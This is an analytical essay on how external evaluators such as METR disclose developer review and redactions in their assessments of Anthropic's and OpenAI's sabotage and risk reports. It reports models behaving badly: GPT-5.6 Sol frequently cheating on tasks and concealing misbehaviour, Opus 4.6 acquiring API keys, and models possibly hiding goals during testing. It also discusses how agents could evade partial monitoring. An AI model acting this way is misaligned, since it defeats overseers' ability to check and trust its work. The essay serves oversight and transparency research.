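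To judge a factual comment properly, an evaluator needs some way to check it, and METR's means of checking were limited. In 2025 it asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's written answers to METR's questions. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it wrote the review, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used to train the newer model.

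The same difficulty came up with a staff survey that Anthropic used as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given some improvements to the software around it. Five initially gave answers suggesting that it could or might. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In its March review, METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on the five, and it could not tell how much. After Anthropic gave it more information, METR saw no reason to think the pressure had been strong, but it noted that it had received only summaries of the conversations.

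### When the developer revises its own report

An evaluator can drop an objection from its review because the developer asked it to or because the developer fixed the problem. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues. METR calls an issue minor if it is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about some claim, though METR does not think it affects the main conclusion.

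METR attributes this drop mainly to changes in Anthropic's report, though it could look like the result of pressure from Anthropic. The published risk report addressed many of the issues METR had raised, and Anthropic answered others in conversation or in writing. METR says Anthropic did not change METR's review during publication review and agreed to link to it as it was.

METR's list shrank from 23 issues to 12, but some of the 12 were new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original 23.

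This outcome is good for readers who want to know whether Opus 4 is dangerous, because Anthropic corrected its argument before publication and METR checked the corrected version. But it leaves readers worse off if they want to know how carefully Anthropic assesses its own models. The published review describes a few of the changes, such as the revision about chain-of-thought training, but does not list the objections that METR dropped. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the totals which objections Anthropic resolved and which, if any, METR was talked out of.

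METR began the review on August 20, 2025, received the last version of Anthropic's report on October 26, and dated its own review October 28. Both documents went through several revisions in those ten weeks, but METR published only its assessment of the final version of Anthropic's report, which makes it even harder to reconstruct what happened.

### Publishing both versions

In March 2026 METR published two reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, one of the text it received on February 11 and one of the text it received on March 3. METR recommended that readers use the first because it covers the report as originally received. Anthropic had not yet updated the public version of its report, so the second review assessed a text that readers could not yet see. METR expected the update to match the March 3 text in content, though not necessarily in wording, and promised a further review if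 any differences materially affected its opinions.

Both reviews list in full the objections METR removed after Anthropic's revision: two significant, six minor, and one already resolved in private correspondence. METR's first significant objection was that Anthropic had based a central argument on the idea that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR thought they could also arise in earlier stages of training. In the second, METR had asked Anthropic to specify which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage, ideally as claims that a test could disprove.

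METR's ratings show the main effect of the revision. Anthropic's first key claim was that a model trained under its current practices was relatively unlikely to have dangerous and coherent goals of its own. In its review of the February text, METR "mostly" agreed with this claim and found significant issues in the reasoning. The March version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the claim and rated the reasoning sufficient.

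Anthropic's revision fixed one part of the argument, but METR's main disagreements remained and its other ratings stayed the same. METR was still uncertain about Anthropic's third claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals during testing. It also still saw a significant issue in the reasoning behind the fourth claim, about the model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out complex plans, because Anthropic lacked direct measurements of how well the model could reason without revealing it.

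Some smaller changes show up only in a line-by-line comparison of the two texts. In the first review, METR wrote that the changes in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were significant enough that the older model's behaviour could not provide strong assurance about the newer one. In the second, it called them "plausibly significant enough". METR notes that it reworded a few issues where Anthropic had resolved part of a disagreement, but does not say which.

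METR used the same approach for the automated-research section, but Anthropic had not sent a revised text by the time METR finished, so the updated review accounts for changes that METR expected the company to make. METR (2026) again recommended the original review to readers and promised another update if the public text differed in important ways.

METR removed two issues from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to make these changes. The significant issue was that Anthropic had summarized the staff survey inaccurately, since one of the five employees it had contacted never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to make this clear. The minor issue was that Anthropic's risk report omitted the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the software improvements that employees should assume. This omission slightly overstated the result.

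In the original review, METR reported a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and in the updated one it reported none. If METR had published only the updated review, it would have given Anthropic credit for a correction the company had not yet made. METR's more serious criticism, that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, is the same in both versions.

Even the two published versions of METR's automated-research review leave out the earliest part of its exchange with Anthropic. The original version assesses the risk report as it stood on April 27, a month after METR sent Anthropic its first list of disagreements. If Anthropic persuaded METR to drop a point on that list during the month, the point may appear in neither version. In the sabotage review, METR labelled three objections that it had withdrawn because of private information from Anthropic, and described another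 that it had downgraded from significant to minor for the same reason. The updated automated-research review has no such entries for withdrawn objections.

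## Reasons given for removing information and how they are checked

METR withdrew objections to Anthropic's arguments because of private explanations, but readers were not told what most of those explanations contained. Developers justify withholding such information by claiming that it would help someone cause harm, compete with the company, or attack it. These claims can be true, but developers can also use them to hide information that is only embarrassing.

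The note on METR's GPT-5.6 Sol post mentions only "sensitive information", which could mean any of the three. Anthropic was more specific in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, giving a reason for each passage it removed.

### Hazardous detail

Evaluators who test biological or cyber capabilities have to handle material that would be dangerous to publish. To test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, an evaluator needs questions that would matter to such a person, along with the correct answers. A transcript in which the model fixes a failed laboratory step could serve as instructions. In cybersecurity, the equivalent is a working attack on a piece of software, or a prompt that bypassed a model's safeguards. Publication is also irreversible, because copies remain after the evaluator takes a report down.

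Evaluators can usually leave this material out without weakening the finding. Suppose a model correctly answers 34 of 50 questions about handling a dangerous pathogen, while specialists with internet access average 28. The evaluator can publish both scores, describe the specialists and say whether the model's safeguards were on, without printing any of the questions. Removing the specialists' average would protect nobody and would leave readers unable to tell whether 34 is a worrying score.

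A specialist can test a claim that a passage is hazardous by comparing it with textbooks and journals. If the same procedure is easy to find, publishing it does little extra harm, although a report that puts scattered steps in the right order could still help someone misuse them. The risk of publishing a software flaw depends mainly on whether the owner has fixed it. An evaluator such as SecureBio may be better able than the developer to judge the biology, while the developer knows more about how people try to misuse its models.

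Under the NDA for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty, participants could not publish even a harmless summary without permission. Anthropic has redacted individual passages from its own risk reports, citing misuse risk as one of two reasons in its 2025 pilot report and "public safety reasons" for one redaction in the Opus 4.6 report.

In its review of the pilot, METR lists the subjects of the redacted passages but does not match each one to a reason. One subject was how Anthropic filters its training data. The misuse ground may have applied here, because someone could learn from a description of what a filter misses which dangerous knowledge the model still has.

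A developer could stretch this reason for removing information by arguing that publishing a high score is itself hazardous, because criminals could use it to choose a model. The argument has some merit, since a ranking of models by their usefulness for attacks would help attackers. But it would also allow a developer to withhold every result showing that its model was dangerous while publishing those that showed it was safe.

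A developer could also describe a failed safeguard as too dangerous to discuss. Anthropic could have done this in August 2026 but instead disclosed a gap in its classifiers, automated filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company wrote in its risk report that the classifiers had not covered chats by contractors for eleven months, until April 2026.

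While the gap was open, Anthropic would have had a good public-safety reason to keep quiet about it, because a malicious contractor could have exploited it. That reason was much weaker four months after the gap closed, when the disclosure was mostly embarrassing. The Next Web considered the gap the most serious matter in the report, although most press coverage led with Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misalignment.

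### Trade secrets and commercial sensitivity

A competitor that learns which training methods worked can skip the experiments that failed. Evidence about how one model differs from the next is especially hard to publish, because it is useful to both safety reviewers and competitors. One such measure is effective compute, which METR describes as an estimate of how much computation would have been needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Suppose a developer trains a new model with three times as much raw computing power, and better algorithms make each unit of computation twice as productive. Effective compute has then increased sixfold:

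3 (raw computing power) × 2 (better algorithms) = 6

A safety reviewer wants the sixfold figure because it roughly indicates how large a jump in ability to expect. But a competitor that had estimated a threefold increase in raw computing power from the size of the developer's data centres could divide six by three and learn that the developer's algorithms had become twice as efficient.

The developer could instead publish a limit, such as "less than ten times". Readers would still learn the jump was bounded, but the competitor could work out only that the algorithms had improved by a factor of less than about 3.3. This compromise doesn't work for every secret, but an evaluator should ask for a less precise version before accepting a deletion.

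A developer that claims trade secrecy should be able to show that the information is not already public and that a competitor could use it. The claim may not hold if the developer's own staff have described the method in a paper or a talk, or if the information concerns an old model whose training methods competitors have overtaken. An evaluator that works with several developers might know that a supposedly secret method is common across the industry, but it could not say so without breaking its agreement with another company.

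Commercial sensitivity is a broader reason for removing information than intellectual property. It can cover a release date, a planned price or a customer's name, which can be valuable to a competitor even though none is a technique to copy. Developers can easily stretch it to cover almost any bad result, because a bad result could reduce their sales.

METR accepted Anthropic's commercial redactions in the pilot partly because the details "would plausibly benefit its competitors". This reasoning works for training methods, but a report that a model cheats on programming tasks could also benefit competitors, by driving customers to them. An evaluator therefore has to ask how competitors would benefit. A developer's objection is reasonable if competitors could use the report to copy its work, but much weaker if customers would leave because they learned about a defect, since informing people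 about defects is one purpose of external evaluation.

### Security

Developers also withhold information about how they protect their systems. Details about which computers store a model's weights (the numbers set in training that make the model work) and who can access those computers would help someone steal the weights. Information about which of an AI agent's actions the company monitors would help the agent avoid detection if it misbehaved inside the company.

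External testing can produce information that attackers could use. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and keeping them secure. METR reports that the exercise uncovered several novel vulnerabilities. Publishing the steps for exploiting a vulnerability before Anthropic had fixed it would help attackers. After the fix, the same steps could help other developers check their own systems.

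Security researchers commonly give the owner of a system time to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. An evaluator could ask for the same arrangement, so that a security redaction ends when the developer fixes the flaw or stops using the system. To justify keeping the passage out, the developer would have to show that the flaw still exists and that a realistic attacker doesn't already know about it.

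Describing weak defences is both more dangerous and more embarrassing than describing strong ones. A developer that monitors very little therefore has a better argument for keeping its monitoring secret than one that monitors nearly everything. If an evaluator accepted that argument without a time limit, the companies with the worst security could withhold the most information.

In at least one case, Anthropic did not insist on this kind of secrecy. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report recommends expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. The 10% figure might help an employee or a model trying to avoid detection, but readers also need it, because a lack of detected incidents is much less reassuring if most activity went unmonitored.

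Developers train new AI models on text from the internet, so a detailed published account of how a model could evade a particular monitor might end up in a later model's training data. In the pilot review, METR suggested that Anthropic explore removing discussions of scheming strategies from this data, so that a model would have to work the strategies out itself.

METR's reviews of both sabotage reports end with a canary string, a unique code that developers can use to recognise a document and exclude it from training. The string only works if developers look for it. But when the concern is that future models could learn from the text, a canary string has an advantage over redaction, because people can still read the whole text.

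### Known cuts to evaluators' own reports

METR's report on GPT-5 is the best-documented case of an evaluator removing material from its own work. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Sato listed what METR had redacted:

- additional details and specific language about the "assurance checklist", a set of statements about the model that METR asked OpenAI to confirm
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
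- some additional context about an interim report that METR shared with OpenAI on August 1, 2025

Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He did not give a separate reason for each one.

The checklist that METR later sent Anthropic, which was similar to the one for GPT-5, suggests why a developer might object to the wording. METR asked Anthropic to confirm that the model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between one observable token, or piece of text, and the next. It also asked about undisclosed innovations that would substantially affect the model's dangerous capabilities, such as a scratchpad shared between many copies of the model. A developer's answers could reveal details of the model's design, and so could the questions if METR had adapted them to something the developer had told it.

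METR published the full checklist of questions for Anthropic but could not publish the answers. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it published a summary of OpenAI's replies, and for GPT-5, it removed some of the specific language.

The exact wording of a statement can matter a great deal. One of the statements METR put to Anthropic was that the model had not received negative reward directly on its chain of thought for reasoning about deception or other misaligned behaviour. A developer could truthfully confirm this even if other parts of training had indirectly taught the model to hide such reasoning. A reader who saw only the summary "training did not penalise misaligned reasoning" might wrongly conclude that the developer had ruled out the indirect effect too.

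OpenAI's objection to the reasoning extracts is probably commercial, because competitors can use a model's reasoning to train their own models. Sato mentions only "longer" extracts, which suggests that METR could keep shorter ones. A short extract can show that a model wrote "this may be a test", but readers need the surrounding text to tell whether this was a passing remark or the reason the model changed its behaviour. Removing longer extracts therefore makes it harder for readers to check the evaluator's interpretation, even if it doesn't change the evaluator's conclusion.

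The removed context about the interim report is harder to assign to any of the three grounds. OpenAI released GPT-5 within days of receiving that report, so the missing text may have mentioned OpenAI's launch plans, which are commercially sensitive until the launch. It may also have described how much METR had established by then, which would help readers judge whether the evaluation could still have influenced the release.

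Sato considered OpenAI's review reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as "a robust formal oversight artifact". That reasoning may not apply to a report that regulators or the developer's board rely on to decide whether a model is safe to release.

The only cut in METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report was to an objection about how similar the model was to its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic had argued that the two were similar enough in training and capabilities that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals of its own. METR disagreed, partly because of what Anthropic had told it privately about the changes in scale and training. It also relied on its own measurements, which it called very uncertain.

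METR had classified this objection as minor. During Anthropic's publication review, METR reworded it to reveal less about the private information. The published version keeps the objection but does not indicate how large the changes were or which of them worried METR.

METR describes the subject of the change in an appendix, so readers can work out which objection was affected, although nothing in the objection itself shows that it was altered. METR also states that the missing information was not essential to any of its major conclusions. Anthropic requested no comparable cuts to METR's reviews of the 2025 pilot report or the automated-research section.

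### Four tests for redactions

Anthropic's redactions to its own risk reports have received a more formal check. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft with proposed redactions and replacement text. It asked METR to comment publicly on whether the redactions were appropriate, without revealing confidential information.

METR says in its pilot review that it was asked to use four of the criteria for this task. It then applied the same criteria to the February version of the Opus 4.6 report and later to the March version (METR, 2026). The table gives the criteria and METR's main findings.

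| Test | Question | 2025 pilot report | Opus 4.6 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Relatively small passages on data filtering, training, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
| Justification | Does METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly? | Yes | Largely, but METR qualified two of the labels |
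| Balance | Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency? | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic could publish part of one passage |
| Materiality | Do the redactions bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | Some were material to METR's assessment | The missing information had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

A redaction can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a developer may correctly label a passage as a trade secret even though the passage is the main evidence for its safety claim. It may also give a false reason for removing a passage that readers don't need. If METR gave only one overall verdict, readers could not tell these cases apart.

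The materiality test covers only redactions that bear on METR's disagreements with the developer. Redacted evidence can matter just as much when it leads a reviewer to agree. If METR accepted a safety claim solely because of a hidden figure, the test would not cover that figure, even though readers could not reach the same conclusion without it. In the pilot, METR interpreted the test more broadly and reported redactions that were material to its assessment of Anthropic's claims.

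### How the 2025 pilot passed

Anthropic marked each redaction in the pilot report where it occurred. METR confirmed this publicly and explained that the marks, together with its confirmation, gave readers some assurance that the redactions did not affect other parts of the text. Marks alone can't show that nothing is missing elsewhere, so someone who has compared both versions has to confirm it.

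METR agreed that all the redacted material fell under Anthropic's two stated reasons, misuse risk and commercial sensitivity. It judged that publishing each redacted part would have done little for transparency or safety, or would have done more harm than good.

Some of the redacted information was nevertheless important to METR's conclusions. One of Anthropic's main claims was that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. It based this claim partly on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic also wanted its conclusions to cover Opus 4.1, so it had to show that Opus 4.1 was not very different from Opus 4. The redacted text contained the evidence for both comparisons.

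METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this evidence publicly. In response, Anthropic added that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective compute used to train Opus 4 and some details about how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed. METR then considered it appropriate to redact the estimate and details themselves, which it described as the only redactions material to its assessment.

Readers learned from the summary what kind of evidence Anthropic had and that an outside organisation had seen it, but they could not check the comparison because the summary omitted the figures. They had to trust METR's interpretation of the figures, which METR had to take from Anthropic.

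METR wrote that its agreement about Opus 4.1 was "based on redacted information". This disclosure is useful because it lets readers give the conclusion less weight than one METR drew from public test results.

Anthropic could also respond publicly to criticism instead of trying to remove it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) presented the company's findings alongside reviews by METR and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team. Both groups had access to evidence beyond the published report. They agreed with its assessment of the level of risk but questioned some of its arguments.

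Bowman and colleagues wrote that they did not endorse every concern in the two reviews, and that more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements. They published the reviews without waiting for consensus, so readers could see both the criticism and that Anthropic disputed some of it.

### How the Opus 4.6 report passed

Anthropic redacted five passages in the Opus 4.6 report and gave its reason for each in a footnote. The reason was "intellectual property protection" for four of them and public safety for the fifth.

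METR considered the intellectual-property labels appropriate overall because they fitted most of the passages. It found that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property, although Anthropic could accurately describe it as commercially sensitive. The distinction matters because readers might assume that an intellectual-property label hides a training technique, when the passage could contain a business plan or something else the company wants to keep from competitors.

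METR would have labelled the fifth passage "public safety and operational security", which implies that the passage also concerned Anthropic's own protective measures. Leaving out operational security made the redaction look slightly more public-spirited than it was, because readers are likely to object less to a redaction they believe protects them than to one that protects the company. METR did not suggest that Anthropic intended this.

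METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could publish some information from one passage with little harm to itself. This mild criticism means that at least one redaction was wider than necessary.

METR did not identify the passage or describe the information that Anthropic could publish. Readers therefore cannot ask Anthropic about the right footnote or tell from METR's review whether the information would interest them. METR could probably have numbered the five redactions and given a verdict on each without revealing secrets.

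METR said the redacted information did not have "a large influence" on its conclusions, which leaves open the possibility of a smaller one. METR tried to indicate wherever redacted passages or private correspondence had informed its opinion, so readers can find at least some of the judgments that depend on hidden evidence.

### Information that was never in the report

The four tests apply only to passages that a developer wrote into its report and then removed. Anthropic gave METR other information that never appeared in the Opus 4.6 report, and METR says it did not review whether each omission was appropriate.

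This information affected METR's review in at least seven places. In several of them, METR could publish what it had learned. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training environments rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments and that staff had done a basic check of those. METR published the failure rate and explained that the staff check had substantially reduced its concern.

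METR could also report that Opus 4.6 had performed poorly on Subversion Strategy, which tests whether a model can misbehave so rarely that its developer never catches it during testing. Anthropic had originally written only that it lacked confidence in the results because it had not managed to draw out the model's full ability. METR had wanted the score to be public too, and Anthropic later resolved the matter by adding information to its March text.

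On other subjects, the published review shows only that private information exists. Anthropic gave METR more details about the model's tendency to acquire API keys, the credentials that let a program use an online service, and said this behaviour had no clear source. METR lists the behaviour among its main examples of misaligned actions but does not include the details. No one has publicly assessed whether Anthropic had a good reason to leave them out of its own report.

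A report can rely on substantial non-public evidence that the four tests do not cover. For the automated-research section of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, so the tests did not apply. METR found that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and the survey of 16 employees. METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

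A developer could avoid redactions entirely by never putting sensitive evidence in the report. A report with five marked redactions may give readers more information than one with none, because the marks show where to ask questions.

METR compared Anthropic's public summaries of the survey and the monitoring with the information it had received privately, and found them generally consistent. This helps readers trust the summaries, but an accurate summary can still omit the most important detail.

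Anthropic reported that none of the 16 survey participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. It privately gave METR the survey questions, in which the lowest probability a participant could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have looked the same even if all 16 had thought there was a 49% chance that the model would meet the threshold. METR could publish this objection because Anthropic did not insist on keeping the questions secret.

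METR also quoted the survey's title, "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and a table heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". ASL-4 is one of Anthropic's levels for classifying dangerous models. METR thought the title and heading could have encouraged employees to understate the model's capabilities. Anthropic let METR publish these details even though they were embarrassing.

Some of the missing evidence would have helped Anthropic's case. The company privately shared an analysis of how its staff used the model, results from a capability index, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found that this material added meaningful evidence of lower risk, but it still needed evidence from outside Anthropic to conclude that the risk was very low. A developer may leave evidence out because publishing it would take work or reveal a secret, so an omission is not in itself a sign that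 the developer is hiding bad news.

METR's ratings for "adequacy of information" partly address this problem by assessing whether the evidence is clearly explained and whether the developer could easily resolve ambiguities by sharing more. METR rated the information in the Opus 4.6 report as sufficient for every claim it assessed on this measure, but declined to judge what Anthropic had left out. A report can therefore contain enough information to follow the argument even if the developer withheld some information without good reason.

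### Anthropic's review of METR's verdict

METR's findings about Anthropic's redactions appeared in documents that Anthropic had also reviewed before publication. If METR had concluded that a redaction was unjustified, Anthropic would have seen the criticism before the public did. For the 2026 reviews, Anthropic could also have blocked publication entirely.

Anthropic let METR publish its criticisms of two labels and its view that one redaction was too broad. It also let METR say whether the publication review had led to any redactions in METR's own text. This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic did not use the process to suppress mild criticism. But METR found the redactions justified overall in both reports, so neither case shows how Anthropic would have responded to a finding that it had hidden an important fact without good reason.

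The confidentiality agreement also limits how well METR can defend its verdict. If another researcher doubted that the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report were reasonable, METR could not quote the passages or explain in detail how it had weighed them. A second reviewer with the same access could give an independent opinion, but more people would then see the confidential information.

A second reviewer would be most useful where METR lacks expertise. In its review of the automated-research section, METR did not closely examine a claim about other scientific fields because it lacked expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR can judge whether a deleted passage affects an argument about misaligned AI, but a group of biologists such as SecureBio could better judge whether a laboratory detail removed for public safety was dangerous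 or already in a textbook.

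## What readers are told about review and edits

In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR told readers that it had reworded one objection and described roughly what the objection was about. External evaluators often disclose less. They may say only that the developer read the draft, or may not mention the developer's review at all.

### From silence to marks in the text

Suppose a developer persuades an evaluator to change "in 12 of 40 runs" to "in some runs" in the earlier invented sentence. A reader's chance of discovering the change depends on what the evaluator discloses.

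If the evaluator doesn't mention any review, readers can't tell whether the developer never saw the draft or asked for dozens of changes under a contract with secret terms. The labels in METR's list of its past work reduce this uncertainty a little. Readers can reasonably assume that no developer edited the three reports marked "No company involvement". The "Partnership" label on the other 19 shows only that a company took part, and METR uses it both for reports that needed the company's approval and for reports that didn't.

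If the evaluator discloses that the developer reviewed the report before publication, readers know that the developer had a chance to object. Review makes some errors less likely, such as a wrong description of the model's training, and the developer can hardly claim afterwards that a finding surprised it. But readers still don't know whether the evaluator was free to ignore the developer's comments.

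Once the evaluator discloses that the developer had to approve the report, readers know that the developer was willing to accept the published version, including any criticism in it. The phrase "in some runs" may then look suspicious, but it could just as well be careless writing.

An evaluator can also state whether the review led to edits. If it writes "The developer requested no changes, and we made none," readers who trust the evaluator can conclude that the review led to no edits. "We made no important changes" is less informative because the evaluator decides what is important. It could truthfully write this after deleting an exact count that it thought didn't matter. If the evaluator says only that there were edits, readers know that the report changed but not where.

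A description of the edits helps readers find what changed. If the evaluator wrote that it had replaced a count with a general phrase in its discussion of monitoring, a reader could find the passage and ask the developer for the number. A mark in the text, such as "in [number removed] of 40 runs", is the most direct way to show where an edit was made. Marks work well for names and numbers, but much less well for changes in emphasis, such as moving a finding from the summary to an appendix, because nothing is missing from the text.

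Evaluators differ in which of these disclosures they make. One may mark every redaction without disclosing whether the developer could have blocked the report, while another may disclose the developer's right to approve the report without describing any edits.

### Nine reports compared

The table shows what the public has learned about the review of nine reports. The evaluators made these disclosures, except where the last column names OpenAI.

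| Report | Review disclosed | Approval right disclosed | Edits disclosed | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5 | Yes | Yes | Cuts that did not affect conclusions or tone; Sato later listed them | Opening note, footnote, forum comment |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Yes | Yes | No changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone | Opening note, footnote |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes | No changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone | Opening note, footnote |
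| METR on Anthropic's 2025 pilot report | Yes | No | Anthropic made no modifications | Appendix, footnote |
| METR on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report | Yes | Yes | METR reworded one minor issue | Appendix |
| METR on Anthropic's automated-research section | Yes | Yes | No redactions | Appendix |
| Apollo Research on o1 | Yes | Only as OpenAI's general policy | None mentioned | OpenAI's post on external testing |
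| Irregular on GPT-5 | Yes | Only as OpenAI's general policy | None mentioned | OpenAI's post on external testing |
| METR and Redwood Research staff on the Hugging Face incident | Yes | A right to redact non-public information | Marked redactions and paraphrases; edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone | Cover, introduction, text, footnotes |

Where a disclosure appears affects how many people see it. METR puts its notes about OpenAI at the top of the report. In its reviews of Anthropic's reports, the same kind of information comes near the end. In the 23-page March version of the Opus 4.6 review, METR discloses on page 19 that Anthropic could veto publication. In the executive summary, it mentions only that an appendix describes the process. METR's web page for the two Opus 4.6 reviews also refers to the appendix and reproduces an executive summary. The full reviews are separate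 PDFs, so a journalist who worked from the summary could easily miss the veto.

### Apollo Research and Irregular

In its November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI disclosed that it had checked Apollo Research's report on o1, Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 and METR's GPT-5 report for confidentiality and accuracy before publication. OpenAI also describes a general practice of approving such publications, so it probably approved these too. It does not say whether it asked for changes.

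This disclosure helps only readers who find OpenAI's post as well as the evaluator's report. OpenAI published the post more than three months after GPT-5's release, too late for anyone who had already relied on Irregular's assessment to decide whether to use the model.

Much of Apollo's later work on OpenAI and Anthropic models has reached the public through the developers' system cards. Readers know that OpenAI has the final say over its cards, but not whether it shortened or reworded a particular finding. Anthropic answered a survey question about company review, but did not address individual Apollo results either.

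OpenAI has published a fuller record of the comments outside assessors made on its own work. Before releasing gpt-oss, a set of models whose weights anyone can download, it fine-tuned them to estimate the most harm a malicious user could do, and asked outside assessors to criticise the method. In its paper and system card, OpenAI listed the recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. An evaluator could publish the same kind of record of a developer's comments on its draft report, leaving out any that would reveal a secret.

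### METR's notes on independence

METR opens its reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol with a "note on independence". In the two later notes, it discloses the NDA and OpenAI's approval in two sentences, then continues in a footnote. METR states only in the footnote that the review did not lead it to change its conclusions, that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them, and that METR doesn't want the public to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, that footnote comes after the appendix.

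METR also said in its GPT-5 note that no other METR report on its website had needed a developer's approval, so readers could tell that the arrangement was new. METR lists eight earlier partnerships. Its statement covered only approval, so developers may still have read and commented on drafts of the other reports.

METR dropped the remark from its later notes. By November 2025, METR could not have repeated the remark unchanged, because the GPT-5 report was an exception to it. But METR could have replaced it with a list of the reports that developers had to approve. Without that list, readers have to check each report to learn how common the requirement has become, and in the Anthropic reviews they have to look in the appendix.

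The two later notes differ slightly. In November 2025, METR wrote that it could freely publish the parts of its evaluation that depended only on "access that is now public". In June 2026, it changed "access" to "information". METR does not explain the change, which may only be a clarification. Readers can work out from either wording which results OpenAI had the least power over.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, those results include METR's measurements of the final model, which customers could use after launch. METR's broader conclusions are harder to classify. METR based its judgment that the model was not far beyond the state of the art partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Its comments on the model's tendency to conceal misbehaviour drew partly on incidents inside OpenAI. OpenAI would have had more power to block conclusions that depended on any of this material that was not public.

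METR does not say in either of the later notes whether it removed anything. Sato gave that information for GPT-5 in a forum comment, but someone who downloads the report may not know the comment exists.

### What METR's statement about tone rules out

In both later notes, METR states that OpenAI's review did not lead it to change its "conclusions, takeaways or tone" or make "any other changes we considered problematic". Sato made a similar claim about the GPT-5 report. If the statement is true, OpenAI did not get METR to reverse a judgement, drop a main finding or describe a worrying result more mildly. This matters because a company with an approval right could have insisted on all three. METR also risks its reputation by making the claim, since people at both organisations would know if it were false.

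The statement does not cover the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR cut extracts from GPT-5's reasoning and details of its checklist, and could still say that its conclusions and tone were the same. The statement also allows for changes that METR did not consider "problematic". These could include a corrected date, or perhaps the removal of a number that METR considered unimportant but another researcher would have wanted.

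The statement is also limited to changes that METR made because of the review. OpenAI can influence a report earlier, when it answers questions or supplies data. For example, confidential information led METR to adopt a 20-hour bound for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This affected a conclusion, but METR treated the information as evidence, and it would be strange to call that interference. The statement also does not cover criticism that an evaluator left out of the draft because it expected an argument.

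METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much can depend on presentation. The model cheated so often that METR's estimate of its time horizon varied enormously with the treatment of those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
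| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR gives the 11.3-hour figure first and says that none of the three figures is a robust measurement. If its draft had begun with the 270-hour figure, the data and the warning would have been the same, but readers would have formed a different impression of the model. METR would probably count reordering the figures as a change that affects a takeaway, and nothing suggests that OpenAI asked for it. Readers can't tell from the published text which figure came first in the draft.

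Readers also cannot tell from the text alone whether a developer's review affected a report's tone. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, then called it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this. It also praised OpenAI for monitoring its internal use of the model and for not training against the chain of thought. OpenAI's communications team reviewed the post, and a suspicious reader might attribute the praise to that review. The praise is also consistent with the reason METR gives, that a company able to catch these problems would probably catch worse ones too.

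To check METR's statement, an outsider would need the draft that METR sent to OpenAI, the published version and OpenAI's comments. The comments are needed because METR may have changed a sentence after finding its own mistake rather than in response to OpenAI. METR could not publish the draft without checking it first, since it may contain the confidential information that the review was meant to catch. A third organisation could compare the documents under an NDA, much as METR compared the two versions of Anthropic's pilot report.

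OpenAI approved a post in which METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's unusually high cheating rate. The post also warned that METR might worry more if future models appeared to behave better, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This gives readers indirect evidence that OpenAI tolerates some unwelcome findings. It doesn't show that OpenAI tolerated all of them, but together with METR's statement it makes heavy editing unlikely.

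OpenAI also had to approve the notes. If OpenAI had forced a change of tone, METR might not have been able to disclose it, and the most METR could have done without lying was to leave the statement out. Readers should therefore notice when a statement that METR usually makes is missing.

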